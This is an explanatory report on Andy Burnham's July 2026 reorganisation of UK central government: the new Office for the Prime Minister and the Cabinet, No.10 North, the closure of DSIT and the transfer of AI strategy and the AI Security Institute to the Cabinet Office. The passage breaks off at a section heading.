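# Andy Burnham's July 2026 reorganisation of UK government and the place of AI in it

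## What Burnham announced on 20 and 21 July 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister of the United Kingdom on 20 July 2026 and reorganised central government the next day. He created a new office to serve the prime minister and the cabinet, with a second base in Manchester. He also closed the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and moved its work to other departments. Responsibility for artificial intelligence (AI) strategy moved to the centre of government, as did the institute that tests advanced AI models for dangers, and a new AI Taskforce was to direct the strategy. The larger aim of the plan was devolution, the transfer of power and money from ministers in London to elected bodies elsewhere in the country.

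### How Burnham came to office

Burnham became prime minister without a general election. In Britain, the monarch appoints the leader of the party with enough support from MPs to win votes in the House of Commons, and a governing party can change its leader between elections. Keir Starmer, who had led Labour to a landslide in 2024, resigned on 22 June 2026, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). He stayed in post while the party chose a successor. Burnham was the only candidate, and *Andy Burnham accuses UK of taking wrong turns since the 1980s* (Lawless, 2026) reported that 379 of the 403 Labour MPs nominated him. He became party leader on Friday 17 July, and the king appointed him prime minister on Monday 20 July. He does not have to hold a general election until 2029.

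Burnham was MP for Leigh from 2001 to 2017 and held three cabinet posts under Gordon Brown between 2007 and 2010. He then spent nine years as mayor of Greater Manchester, until June 2026, when he won a by-election in Makerfield and returned to the Commons (Global Government Forum, *Britain’s likely next prime minister sets out plan for ‘more streamlined state’*, 2026). By his own account, he based his proposals for the country on the way he had run Greater Manchester, with councils, businesses, universities and unions working to a common plan for the area.

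### Number 10, the Cabinet Office and the departments

A UK government department is a ministry with its own budget and field, such as health or trade. Ministers lead it, usually under a secretary of state who sits in the cabinet, and civil servants staff it. Number 10 is the prime minister's office in Downing Street, with its political advisers and officials. The Cabinet Office is a separate department that supports the prime minister and the cabinet and coordinates the rest of government. Before Burnham took office, the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how central government works, wrote of "the twin problems of a weak No.10 and unfocused Cabinet Office".

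When a prime minister creates, closes, merges or renames departments, or moves functions between them, officials call it a machinery of government change. Such changes are routine. Hansard's *Written Statements* (2024), part of the official record of Parliament, shows that Starmer renamed the local government ministry within days of taking office and moved responsibility for relations with the European Union from the Foreign Office to the Cabinet Office. In April 2026 he moved the management of a national security fund, also from the Foreign Office to the Cabinet Office, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). Both times he used a written ministerial statement, a formal announcement to Parliament, and opened by saying that he was making it "to bring to the House's attention" what he had changed. He was informing Parliament and did not ask for its approval.

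Burnham used the same procedure on a larger scale. He abolished one department, renamed two others and created a new one centred on himself.

### The sequence from 20 to 27 July

Burnham's first public act as prime minister was a speech outside 10 Downing Street on 20 July, which LabourList's *‘Circuit breaker for Britain’* prints in full. He said that Britain had taken "some wrong turns" in the 1980s, when political power was centralised and economic power privatised, and he promised "a new political model and a new economic model". He committed to stronger public control of essentials, public procurement that favours British industry, more council homes, help with the cost of living and an end to rough sleeping. He also promised a ten-year plan later in the year. He did not mention AI or any other technology.

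Burnham then named his cabinet. The UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists John Healey as chancellor of the exchequer, the finance minister, and Louise Haigh as first secretary of state and minister for the Cabinet Office. It lists Jonathan Reynolds as Secretary of State for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The government did not set out the remit of his department until the next day.

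That came in a written statement (HLWS298) on the afternoon of Tuesday 21 July. Baroness Smith of Basildon, the leader of the House of Lords, made it on the prime minister's behalf. *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet* (Markson, 2026) quotes her: "Where possible, these machinery of government changes will take practical effect from today." So, at least on paper, there was no consultation or transition period.

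On 22 July the government published a fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, which shares much of its wording with Smith's statement to the Lords. An edit on 27 July only shortened the new business department's abbreviation from DBIST to BIST. The fact sheet and the statement differ in small ways. Smith said that the Treasury and the local government ministry would keep "some remaining functions" in local growth and devolution, which the fact sheet does not mention. She also listed the digital work going to the culture department. NCC's *Prime Minister announces restructure of Whitehall*, a caravan industry body's summary for its members, includes that list: digital foundations, digital transformation, digital inclusion and skills, information resilience and online harms.

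The table lists all the changes. OPMC stands for the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, MHCLG for the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, and DCMS for the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

| Change | From | To | About AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPMC, housing Number 10, No.10 North and core Cabinet Office functions | New | Centre of government | No |
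| No.10 North, the prime minister's office in Manchester | New | OPMC | No |
| Local economic growth and devolution strategy | MHCLG | No.10 North | No |
| Local economic growth policy | Treasury | No.10 North | No |
| AI Taskforce, with a prime ministerial adviser on AI | New | OPMC | Yes |
| AI strategy | DSIT | Cabinet Office | Yes |
| AI adoption in the civil service and wider public sector | DSIT | Cabinet Office | Yes |
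| AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models | DSIT | Cabinet Office | Yes |
| OneGov Delivery Agency, for recruitment, pensions, vetting and other internal services | New | Arm's length from the Cabinet Office | No |
| Office for Equality and Opportunity | Cabinet Office | MHCLG | No |
| Office for Impact Economy | Cabinet Office | DCMS | No |
| Digital identity policy | Cabinet Office | DCMS | No |
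| Public Sector Fraud Authority | Cabinet Office | Department for Work and Pensions | No |
| Investment Security Unit | Cabinet Office | BIST | No |
| Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds and sets standards for online services | DSIT | DCMS | No |
| Telecoms, online safety and disinformation; "Digital" returns to the department's name | DSIT | DCMS | No |
| Science and innovation; the business department takes its new name | DSIT | BIST | No |
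| Closure of DSIT | DSIT | None | No |

### How much of the plan concerned AI

Four of the eighteen rows are about AI. The total depends a little on how the items are divided, but other ways of counting give a similar answer. AI appears in three of the fact sheet's seventeen paragraphs, not counting bulleted lists, and all three are under the heading for the OPMC. It does not appear in the paragraph on the closure of DSIT, where the government argued that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and so belong inside other departments.

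The press read the plan the same way. Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to ‘rewire government’* (2026) has a headline about government in general, and it covers AI in one sentence on the taskforce and the Cabinet Office and two near the end on Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who attends cabinet.

The government said it wanted "to slim down the centre", and it moved five functions from the Cabinet Office to other departments. AI was a small part of the announcement, but it was one of only two policy fields that Burnham chose to bring closer to himself. The other was local growth and devolution, which was the purpose of the reorganisation. The government's stated reason for moving AI, given in the fact sheet, was the "urgency" of using it to transform the civil service. It gave no separate reason for moving AISI, which tests models for dangers.

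AI then received little attention for some weeks. The House of Lords Library (2026) summarised the new government's programme for peers ahead of a debate on 3 September. It sorted the policy announcements under ten headings, from energy bills to farming, with none for AI. The reactions it collected from opposition leaders were about tax, the cost of living, climate change and Scotland, and did not mention AI. Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, called No.10 North a "gimmick".

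### The word "rewire"

Burnham inherited the slogan from Starmer, who had called for the "complete rewiring of the British state". Under Starmer, the phrase had much to do with technology. The UK government's *Prime Minister* (2025), the press release for his March 2025 plan to reshape the state, said a "digital revolution" would underpin the reforms. It promised that technology and AI teams would make public services more efficient, with help from 2,000 new apprentices. Starmer's ministers were still using the word a year later. Parallel Parliament's *All 25 Written Statements debates in the Commons on 26th Mar 2026* (2026) includes a statement on reforms to "re-wire" public services, the civil service and regulatory duties, intended to shorten the time between a minister's decision and its effect on citizens.

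Makeham had already interpreted the phrase differently in *Rewiring government*, a guest paper for the Institute for Government. Makeham argued that Starmer's pledge called for a smaller central government that set broad outcomes and left the decisions to local people. This is much closer to what Burnham came to mean by the phrase.

Burnham set out his plan in Manchester on 29 June, in his first speech after Starmer's resignation. The Irish Times' *Andy Burnham outlines plan to shift power from London* (2026) quotes him on a prime minister's office in the north that would be the "nerve centre of a rewired Britain". He gave that office three tasks: to extend public ownership of essentials such as water, energy and housing, to reindustrialise large parts of the country, and to regenerate neglected towns. The "more streamlined state" in Global Government Forum's headline comes from the same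 speech. In context, Burnham was promising a state "with a clearer purpose to power up all parts of the country", and was talking about where decisions are made, not about automation.

The phrase became official language over the next month. On 21 July the new administration said it was "fundamentally rewiring the state". On 31 July the cabinet issued a policy statement, *Rewiring the state*, on moving power and funding from Whitehall to local leaders. *Civil service ‘must become smaller and more strategic’, Burnham says* (Dunton, 2026) describes the statement as seven pages long. Ministers also adopted a rule of "devolving by default", which requires a secretary of state who is designing or altering a policy to justify keeping it at the centre. Ten days earlier, the government had moved AI strategy into the Cabinet Office. The two decisions do not strictly conflict, since some work, such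 as testing frontier models, plausibly has to be national. The need for national control is less obvious for the adoption of AI in public services, many of which councils and mayors run.

### What Burnham had said about AI before July

Burnham had previously said little about AI. According to press accounts from May, when he was still mayor, he argued that government could not leave AI and industrial strategy to the market and needed strong public control over both. He also had some record on digital matters in Manchester, which Emer Coleman, a former senior official at GDS, recalled in an open letter in Computer Weekly, *Dear Andy Burnham, a word about the government AI strategy*. She wrote that as mayor he had opened and supported The Federation, a shared workspace for technology firms that signed up to co-operative values, and had launched his digital strategy for the city there. Coleman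 wanted him to keep large technology companies at a distance, so she had a reason to remember him as sympathetic.

Burnham said less about AI as a candidate. In *The six principles of AI*, a newspaper column of 3 July, Naughton (2026) wondered whether Burnham had thought much about the subject and concluded that if so, "he's been keeping it to himself". Richard Whittle, a professor of AI and public policy, noted in the University of Salford's *Manchesterism is the missing piece of a national AI policy* (2026) that in the Manchester speech Burnham "says nothing about artificial intelligence". Whittle thought this was a pity, because he saw devolution as what British AI policy lacked. He argued that the policy was too centralised, relying on a few laboratories, investors and Whitehall units, and that local institutions were often better placed to steer employers towards using AI to support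 workers instead of replacing them. He also warned that councils would repeat the same mistakes if devolution came without the money and expertise to judge AI systems. Burnham did the opposite of what Whittle had recommended, at least on strategy.

The Financial Times reported on 2 July that Burnham's advisers planned to revamp the national AI strategy. A hostile commentary in UnHerd (2026) quotes the report as saying that they wanted to turn "away from what they claim is a US-centric model". When the chair of a parliamentary committee put the same report to a witness, the UK Parliament transcript recorded the team's worry as "unfettered tech boosterism". According to Coleman's account of the article, the team's alternative was "making tech work for people", including retraining for workers who might lose their jobs to AI. All of this comes from unnamed advisers speaking to one newspaper,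 so it is weak evidence of what Burnham himself had decided.

The fullest account is *Andy Burnham's AI Question* by the journalist Rowland Manthorpe, who spoke to sources before the handover. He found that Burnham's team did not see AI "as a priority in itself" and was trying to fit it into an existing agenda of decentralisation and public service reform. He named Josh Simons and Antonio Weiss as the principal advisers. Simons, an MP who once worked for Meta's AI division, had written a book in favour of regulating technology platforms as utilities. Weiss, a writer and academic, had called for wider use of technology in public services. Manthorpe's sources said the team thought the Starmer government was getting a lot right on AI. They said it wanted practical benefits in public services, AI industries outside London, and less dependence on the United States, though it had yet to define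 what that would involve.

The July plan fits parts of that description, since public sector transformation is in the taskforce's remit and AI is part of a larger programme about something else. But the description does not predict the move to the centre. Tim Flagg, who runs the trade association UKAI, came closer to predicting it as Burnham took office. He told the trade publication Capacity that a change of department need not mean a loss of interest, and that AI might end up "at the very heart of the Cabinet Office". He worried that reorganising would cause delays.

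Manthorpe had asked whether the "not a priority" policy would survive an AI shock, but it did not last long in any case. In September Burnham told world leaders in New York that he wanted Britain to lead in writing rules against the spread of rogue AI. According to Hughes (2026), in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, this position was likely to bring him into conflict with Donald Trump. By 30 November he was warning that AI development could outpace human control, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

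## The Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet

Until July 2026, Number 10 was administratively a small part of the Cabinet Office. Gould (2024) confirmed in *10 Downing Street*, an answer to a parliamentary question, that the Prime Minister's Office remained "a business unit of the Cabinet Office" for management and staffing. The office had 235 permanent civil servants in November 2024, excluding political advisers, according to the UK government. The whole Cabinet Office had 6,315 full-time staff that year, up from about 1,990 in 2014, according to *Part Two* of a report on reforming Downing Street by the Future Governance Forum, a think tank.

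Burnham moved the prime minister's staff out of a large department with many other jobs and into the OPMC, which brings together Number 10, No.10 North and the Cabinet Office teams that work directly for the prime minister and the cabinet. One of those teams, the Economic and Domestic Secretariat, follows policy in the departments and helps ministers reach collective decisions on domestic affairs.

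### Who runs it

Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and the prime minister's most senior official, leads the office, and Louise Haigh leads it politically. According to the Institute for Government's *Six things we learned from Andy Burnham's government formation*, Haigh's title of first secretary of state marks her as senior to other secretaries of state and, in practice, as one of Burnham's closest deputies. She also heads the Cabinet Office and No.10 North, the Manchester base.

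The officials below them took up their posts within days. *Key officials appointed to lead No.10 North and OneGov Delivery Agency* (Markson, 2026) reports that Dan York-Smith stayed in charge of Number 10 as principal private secretary, and that Sam Lister, who had run industrial strategy at the business department, took over No.10 North. Cat Little remained accounting officer of the Cabinet Office, the official who answers personally to Parliament for its spending.

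The boundary between the OPMC and the rest of the Cabinet Office is less clear. The principle seems to be that work for the prime minister and cabinet belongs in the OPMC, and work on behalf of the whole civil service belongs in the Cabinet Office proper. Baroness Smith's statement to the Lords put only the teams directly serving the prime minister and cabinet inside the OPMC, but Markson wrote two days later that it would house "a slimmed-down Cabinet Office". The government split AI work between the two, putting the taskforce in the OPMC and assigning AI strategy to the Cabinet Office.

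### What moved in and what moved out

The government moved devolution and local growth into No.10 North, arguing that separate parts of Whitehall had been deciding which powers to give local leaders and how to help their economies grow, and that the two needed to be in one place. The housing ministry and the Treasury kept some of the work, so No.10 North sets the direction but doesn't have all the staff who carry it out.

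Digital identity was one of five functions that left the Cabinet Office. It moved to the culture department without its main project, because Burnham had scrapped Starmer's Digital ID programme on his first day, according to the Institute for Government. The Public Sector Fraud Authority moved to the Department for Work and Pensions, though the Treasury still sponsors it. The Investment Security Unit, which screens takeovers for national security risks, moved to the business department.

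The Cabinet Office's service work went instead to the OneGov Delivery Agency, which runs it at arm's length. Ministers set the agency's task, and a chief executive manages it from day to day. The chief executive is Clive Maxwell, previously second permanent secretary at the energy department, and the Centre for Science and Policy's *Clive Maxwell* profile dates his appointment to July 2026. Paying pensions and running the ministerial car service have little to do with advising a prime minister, so moving such work out is probably the least controversial part of the design.

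### The Institute for Government's design

The idea for the OPMC comes most directly from the Institute for Government's *Power with purpose* (2024), the final report of its Commission on the Centre of Government. Hannah White, the institute's director, chaired the commission, and the historian Anthony Seldon was her deputy. The commission took evidence for a year from former prime ministers, senior officials and others.

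They concluded that prime ministers had become executive leaders of the government without getting the staff that role required. Number 10 was "underpowered but compulsively involved in detail", and the Cabinet Office had become too "bloated and unfocused" to make up for it. Neither set a strategy that lasted, so the Treasury filled the gap through its control of budgets. Ministers had stopped taking big decisions in cabinet, and the cabinet secretary's job had become too broad for one person.

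The commission recommended breaking up the Cabinet Office. Its strategic teams would merge with Number 10 to form a Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, led by a cabinet secretary. A second new department, led by a separate head of the civil service, would manage the civil service. The commission also wanted a powerful first secretary of state, a small executive committee of senior ministers and a new law on the civil service. The government would announce its priorities in the King's Speech at the start of each parliament, and the Treasury would share the strategy and budget process with the centre.

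Burnham adopted the merger and the first secretary, but he kept the Cabinet Office and created no department for the civil service. The July changes did not include the executive committee, the new law or the separation of the two top jobs. He could not have followed the advice on the King's Speech in July, because he took over in the middle of a parliament with Starmer's legislative programme already under way. White nonetheless said, in the Institute for Government's *Burnham's OPMC creation follows IfG's Commission on the Centre of Government recommendations*, that the government "has adopted the recommendations of our Commission". That overstates the case, since Burnham had adopted one of the seven recommendations and roughly half of another.

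### The Future Governance Forum's design

The second source is *In Power 01: Transforming Downing Street*, a November 2025 report by the Future Governance Forum, a think tank that describes itself as progressive. Helen MacNamara, a former deputy cabinet secretary, and Nathan Yeowell led the work.

Its diagnosis overlaps with the commission's but has more to do with how people at the centre worked. In the Future Governance Forum's *Part One*, MacNamara and Yeowell say it was "surprisingly hard" to find out who was responsible for what, the current crisis set the pace of everyone's work, and staff under pressure closed themselves off from outsiders. They give the example of Starmer's Mission Delivery Unit, which was supposed to drive his five main goals. It sat in the Cabinet Office, other departments did not understand its remit, and it struggled until he moved the delivery function into Number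 10 in September 2025. Burnham was partly continuing work begun under Starmer, who had also given Darren Jones, his chief secretary, the job of bringing Number 10 and the Cabinet Office closer together, as Jones recalled in the Cabinet Office's *Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister address to the FDA union*.

The forum proposed a Downing Street department separate from the Cabinet Office. A leadership team of seven would oversee four groups, covering long-term strategy, policy and delivery, diplomacy and security, and the prime minister's private office. The forum argued that a hard boundary would show which team was leading on an issue, allow the prime minister to appoint ministers inside his own department, and free it from the Cabinet Office's hiring procedures. The cabinet secretary would look after the principles of cabinet government and run the civil service, but would no longer drive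 the prime minister's agenda day to day.

They also proposed that the strategy group form a view of how government should handle AI as a whole, while DSIT kept responsibility for individual policies and technologies. Burnham closed DSIT, so he could not divide the work this way.

| | Institute for Government, 2024 | Future Governance Forum, 2025 | Burnham, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prime minister's staff | Merge with the cabinet secretariats | Form a Downing Street department of their own | Merged with the cabinet teams |
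| Cabinet Office | Break up | Keep; wider reform left aside | Kept, with fewer functions |
| Managing the civil service | New department | Cabinet secretary | No new department; some services to OneGov |
| Role of the cabinet secretary | Leads the new department | Steps back from the prime minister's daily agenda | Leads the OPMC |
| Ministerial support | First secretary of state | Ministers inside the new department | First secretary of state |
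| Location | Downing Street and 70 Whitehall | Downing Street | London and Manchester |

The Future Governance Forum's *A man in a hurry* argued for a stronger organisation around the prime minister, and Adam Terry, the forum's new director, called the OPMC "consistent with what we argued for". The OPMC shares that aim, but its structure follows the forum's proposal less closely. Burnham put the cabinet secretary in charge of the whole office, whereas the forum wanted her at some distance from the prime minister's daily business. The forum's influence is easier to see in the appointments. James Purnell, who sat on the steering group for its report, is now Burnham's chief of staff, and Yeowell is his special adviser on devolution, local government and Wales.

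### The argument over a prime minister's department

The idea had broad support, including from outside Labour. Hoare (2026), a Conservative MP who chairs the Commons committee on public administration, made the case in *I'm now convinced of the need for an Office* three weeks before Burnham took office. He argued that the centre of government was trying to drive change "with one arm tied behind its back". Michael Bichard, a former permanent secretary, had served on another commission that proposed a similar department in 2021. He told Markson (2026), in *Finally, an Office for the PM and Cabinet*, that the Cabinet Office had "silted up" with services and initiatives and had stopped being "an engine for change".

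Seldon also told Markson that about 70 countries have copied the British system to some degree, and that many of them, including Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Ireland, put the prime minister and the cabinet in one department. He expected a unified centre to produce costed plans that outlast a news cycle and to make the cabinet a place where ministers make decisions again. The Future Governance Forum points out, however, that Australia has both a department of neutral civil servants and a separate office of political appointees. Australia's example is evidence that a prime minister's department can work, but not that Britain should put civil servants and political appointees in the same one.

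Much of the praise in July came from people who had proposed the change, among them White, Seldon, Bichard and Terry. Hannah Keenan, who works on civil service reform at the Institute for Government, was more guarded than her own chief executive. She broadly welcomed the OPMC but told Markson that it could turn out to be a "rebranding exercise". Abolishing the Cabinet Office would have forced ministers to decide where each of its functions belonged. With an OPMC, a Cabinet Office and a OneGov Delivery Agency, they could "dodge doing that". Bichard saw a related danger, that a slim centre gradually collects work that has no obvious place elsewhere. There is already some evidence of this, since the announcement that slimmed down the Cabinet Office also gave it three new responsibilities for AI.

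Hoare told Markson that his committee would ask how the office could "convene, coordinate and compel" secretaries of state, and that his question for Haigh was "Precisely what powers does she have?" The July announcement moved teams and responsibilities but gave Haigh no stated power to overrule another minister.

A more basic objection is that better planning at the centre does not work. Flinders (2024), in *Power with Purpose*, summarises a critique by the political scientist Patrick Dunleavy, who called the commission's report a "naïve plan". Dunleavy did not believe in the small executive committee or the list of priorities, and he thought the proposed civil service department "weak and hapless". He would have moved control of public spending from the Treasury to a new department for finance, procurement and productivity. Burnham left out most of what Dunleavy attacked, and also Dunleavy's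 alternative. The Institute for Government's *The next prime minister*, a list of advice for Burnham, had warned against splitting the Treasury because of the cost and time involved.

Even well-designed reorganisations disrupt and distract, which is why the Institute for Government said it is "usually the first to urge caution" about them. It made an exception for the centre of government because it thought the existing structure was preventing governments from delivering their priorities. Seldon told Markson that the new office would fail unless AI was central to every part of it, and that an AI minister was "meaningless" as a solution.

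### No.10 North and the promise to devolve

Burnham had promised "the biggest rebalancing of power our country has seen" (Carey, 2026, *Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government loses devolution role*). His first step was to move power over devolution from two departments into his own office. His supporters see no contradiction in this. Bichard argued that people "don't give away power naturally", so someone has to make departments do it, and only an office with authority across Whitehall can. He recalled that after the 1997 election, when Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland were due to get their own governments, Tony Blair told permanent secretaries that everything would be devolved unless they could make a case against it.

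This argument is reasonable, because a prime minister has a better chance than a housing secretary of persuading the Treasury or the transport department to give up budgets. But it only works if the centre then passes the power on, and some of the official language suggests other ambitions. The UK government described No.10 North as "the dominant driver of the UK's economy", which seems at odds with the office's purpose of letting other people decide.

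No.10 North opened on Friday 24 July with a meeting of cabinet ministers, senior officials and regional mayors. Lawless (2026) reported in *Burnham caps busy first week as UK's new prime minister* that Burnham would work there at least one day a week. For the time being, No.10 North shared an office building with a branch of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. At the end of July, mayors attended the first meeting of a new National Economic Council and asked for more staff capacity, faster decisions and a closer partnership with government.

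The UK government's *Whitehall officials to be posted into mayors' offices* set out its response a month later. Each mayoral authority, a body that joins several councils under a mayor, would receive between five and ten civil servants for six to nine months from the autumn, with skills chosen by the mayor. Eighteen authorities were due to take part, so the pilot would involve between 90 and 180 people. Another programme would give mayoral authorities better access to government data and more training in AI and data skills. The government called the secondments the largest transfer of Whitehall capacity to local leaders so far. That may be right, but the officials are on loan, and the package gave mayors no new legal powers or tax revenue. The government also listed the office's other achievements in its first month, including meetings with mayors, a route for them to report obstacles to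 growth, and support for local control of buses in the West Midlands, though a month is too short to expect much more.

A second base also creates a practical risk. Before Burnham took office, the Institute for Government warned that two sets of advisers, each claiming to speak for the prime minister, "would spell disaster and deadlock". It advised him to put a senior politician in charge in Manchester, and he did. In the Commons on 2 September, Sir Julian Lewis, a Conservative MP, asked Haigh to publish how many people worked permanently in each office and how many travelled between them (Lewis, 2026, *CABINET OFFICE*). Haigh agreed that moving jobs out of London had traditionally led to duplication and said the government was trying to fix that. She pointed to the Treasury's Darlington campus as a model but did not give the staff numbers he had asked for.

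### The office in December 2026

On 8 September, seven weeks after the OPMC began operating, the Cabinet Office's *Cat Little Appointed as New Permanent Secretary* announced that Little, the OPMC's most senior manager under Romeo, would move to the enlarged business department once the government found a successor. By 4 December it had found only an interim one, Juliet Chua, who ran the Economic and Domestic Secretariat. According to the Cabinet Office's *Juliet Chua appointed as the Interim Permanent Secretary* (2026), she will take over on 1 January 2027 and serve until an open competition produces a permanent head.

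In its September announcement, the government called Little the permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office. In its December announcement, it called Chua's post permanent secretary of the OPMC, and Romeo thanked Little for leading "the department over the last two years", although the OPMC was less than five months old. Romeo evidently regards the OPMC as the Cabinet Office under a new name, at least in terms of its management. But the Cabinet Office still exists, and it published both announcements.

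That is close to what Keenan had feared, but Maxwell has a separate agency to run, and No.10 North has a director and a programme of work. The Prime Minister's Office's *About us* page (2014, since updated) describes No.10 North as the prime minister's "centre for devolution and local growth".

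## The closure of the science and technology department

The AI teams that moved to the centre of government in July 2026 came from DSIT, which Burnham closed after less than three and a half years. AI was the best-known part of DSIT's work but a small part of its spending. According to Times Higher Education's *DSIT's likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026), DSIT's budget was £13.9 billion in 2025-26. About £8.8 billion of this was for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes research grants, and £2.7 billion was Britain's contribution to European Union programmes. Together these made up more than four-fifths of the budget, so most of the money affected by the closure was for science.

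### What DSIT did

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, set up DSIT on 7 February 2023. It combined parts of the old business and energy department with the digital work of the culture department, according to Cliffipedia's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. The order covering the new secretary of state, *Secretaries of State for Energy Security and Net Zero* (2023), did not come into force until 3 May.

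Sunak wanted Britain to be a science and technology "superpower" by 2030, and he used the new department to signal this ambition at home and abroad. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government, Dunlop calls the department's creation a rare case of a well-thought-out reorganisation. A former DSIT insider, writing on the higher education site Wonkhe, recalls that the main benefit was that staff no longer had to compete with the Olympics, steel or the Post Office for a minister's time. The writer also recalls that former culture department staff found the switch from Google Docs to Microsoft Word "particularly painful", and that equalising terms of employment took a long time.

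DSIT oversaw the creation of AISI and published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the Starmer government's main AI programme. It also housed the Sovereign AI Unit, a £500 million effort to back British AI. *After DSIT*, an assessment by the Institute of Directors, which represents business leaders, says technology companies came to treat the department as a "single front door" to government.

Labour kept the department and added to it. On 8 July 2024, four days after the general election, DSIT (2024) announced that it would become "the centre for digital expertise and delivery in government". GDS, i.AI and the Central Digital and Data Office moved to DSIT from the Cabinet Office, according to Penketh's briefing for BCS, the professional body for IT. In June 2025 Starmer (2025), in *Machinery of Government*, announced that responsibility for government and public sector cyber security would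 also move from the Cabinet Office to DSIT. In October he made DSIT responsible for designing and building the digital identity scheme, with the Cabinet Office in overall charge, according to UK Parliament's *Machinery of Government* (2025).

DSIT kept gaining responsibilities until the end of that year. In November, Narayan (2025), in *UK Space Agency*, told Parliament that the government was bringing the agency together with DSIT's own space directorate. In December, Starmer (2025) moved responsibility for severe space weather, such as solar storms, from the energy department to DSIT. By then DSIT was funding physics laboratories, running the government's main website, overseeing the data protection regulator and testing advanced AI models. Some of these jobs had little to do with each other, which weakens descriptions of the closure as the break-up of a coherent whole.

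### Where each function went

The July fact sheet assigned the broad subjects to departments but did not mention the Sovereign AI fund, i.AI, data protection or the adoption of AI by private companies. Other sources cover most of these.

The most detailed account is an internal document reported in Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?* and confirmed by DSIT. It lists cyber security and digital infrastructure among the work going to DCMS, and the UK Space Agency, the Met Office and the Intellectual Property Office among the bodies going to BIST. City AM's *'Phenomenal waste of time'* reported that the Sovereign AI fund would also go to BIST. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) cites Tom Loosemore, a co-founder of GDS, as saying that i.AI would go to DCMS and that BIST would handle AI adoption in the economy.

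In September, the culture and business secretaries confirmed in a joint letter that BIST now oversees UKRI (Nandy and Reynolds, 2026). Also in September, DCMS set out its new structure in a chart for the Commons committee that scrutinises it (DCMS, 2026).

| Function | Where it is now | How firm this is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI strategy | Cabinet Office, with the AI Taskforce in the OPMC | Announced in July |
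| AISI | Cabinet Office | Announced in July |
| AI adoption in the public sector | Cabinet Office | Announced in July, but the government's chief AI officer is in DCMS |
| AI regulation | Cabinet Office or BIST | Disputed |
| AI adoption in the economy | BIST | Press reports only |
| Sovereign AI fund | BIST | Press reports only |
| Science and innovation policy | BIST | Announced in July |
| Research funding through UKRI | BIST | Ministers' letter, September |
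| UK Space Agency, Met Office, Intellectual Property Office | BIST | Internal DSIT document |
| GDS | DCMS | Announced in July |
| i.AI | DCMS, as part of GDS | Outside accounts agree; the DCMS chart does not name it |
| Telecoms and digital infrastructure | DCMS | Announced in July |
| Online safety and disinformation | DCMS | Announced in July |
| Digital identity | DCMS | Announced in July; the policy role came from the Cabinet Office |
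| Government cyber security | DCMS | Internal DSIT document and DCMS chart |
| Data protection | DCMS | Unknown at first, settled by September |
| AI and copyright | Unclear | MPs were still asking in October |

Data protection was the first gap outsiders noticed. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* reported that nobody yet knew which department would sponsor the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. *Review of UK data protection regulator handed to govt's culture department* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that DCMS took charge of a planned independent review of how the regulator runs itself on 29 July. The September chart lists the regulator, now called the Information Commission, among the responsibilities that passed from DSIT to DCMS.

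It is less clear which department is responsible for AI regulation. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* places it in BIST. Donna Phillips, who chairs the Royal Statistical Society's AI taskforce, also assumed that AI was going to the business department, and told Computer Weekly that the move could disrupt work on regulation. But when the chair of the Commons business committee wrote to the government about AI regulation in September, Narayan (2026) replied from the Cabinet Office and referred him to an article in the Times for the government's approach. This suggests that the Cabinet Office speaks for the government on AI regulation, but it is weak evidence because Narayan holds posts in both departments.

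It seems unsettled which department is responsible for AI and copyright, the question of whether developers may train models on creative work without permission. In *AI and copyright* (2026), a letter of 13 October to a DCMS minister, the House of Commons committee chair Caroline Dinenage wrote that it "remains unclear" which minister and department were in the lead. DCMS looks after the creative industries, BIST has the Intellectual Property Office, and the Cabinet Office is responsible for AI strategy, so all three have a claim.

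Some related work was never in DSIT. Skills England, which covers AI skills, stayed in the Department for Work and Pensions, and the National Cyber Security Centre stayed in GCHQ.

### The argument for closing it

The government justified the closure by saying that technology is part of every policy area and should not be handled separately. Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, defended this in the House of Lords the day after the announcement. City AM quotes her as saying, "We should not see science and technology as an isolated issue."

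Science and technology do concern every department, but so does public money, and that isn't treated as a reason to close the Treasury. A subject that concerns every department may still need one department whose main job it is. Burnham seems to have accepted this for AI, since he brought AI strategy together at the centre of government on the same day that he dispersed the rest of DSIT's work.

The argument is more convincing when limited to science and business. Reynolds said that putting research in the same department as business and trade would help turn British inventions into products. The Institute of Directors has argued for years that technology policy should not stand alone, because growth depends on ordinary firms adopting new technology as well as on laboratories inventing it. Its assessment of the closure, the most even-handed of the business reactions, includes fragmentation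 and lost focus among the risks.

Several people who had worked on science in government welcomed the merger. Greg Clark, a former Conservative science minister, said in Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'* (2026) that government "has too many silos" and that reuniting science with business could make both more effective. George Freeman, a former DSIT science minister, wanted research embedded across the economy, from satellite manufacturing in Glasgow to semiconductors in south Wales. Diana Beech, a former DSIT adviser, thought scientists there had become "a little too comfortable" making their case to people who already agreed with them, and that in a larger department they would have to show what research does for productivity.

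Beech's view deserves some weight because former advisers more often defended the department. Tom Skinner, another former adviser, called its abolition "an act of national self-harm".

### The critics of DSIT

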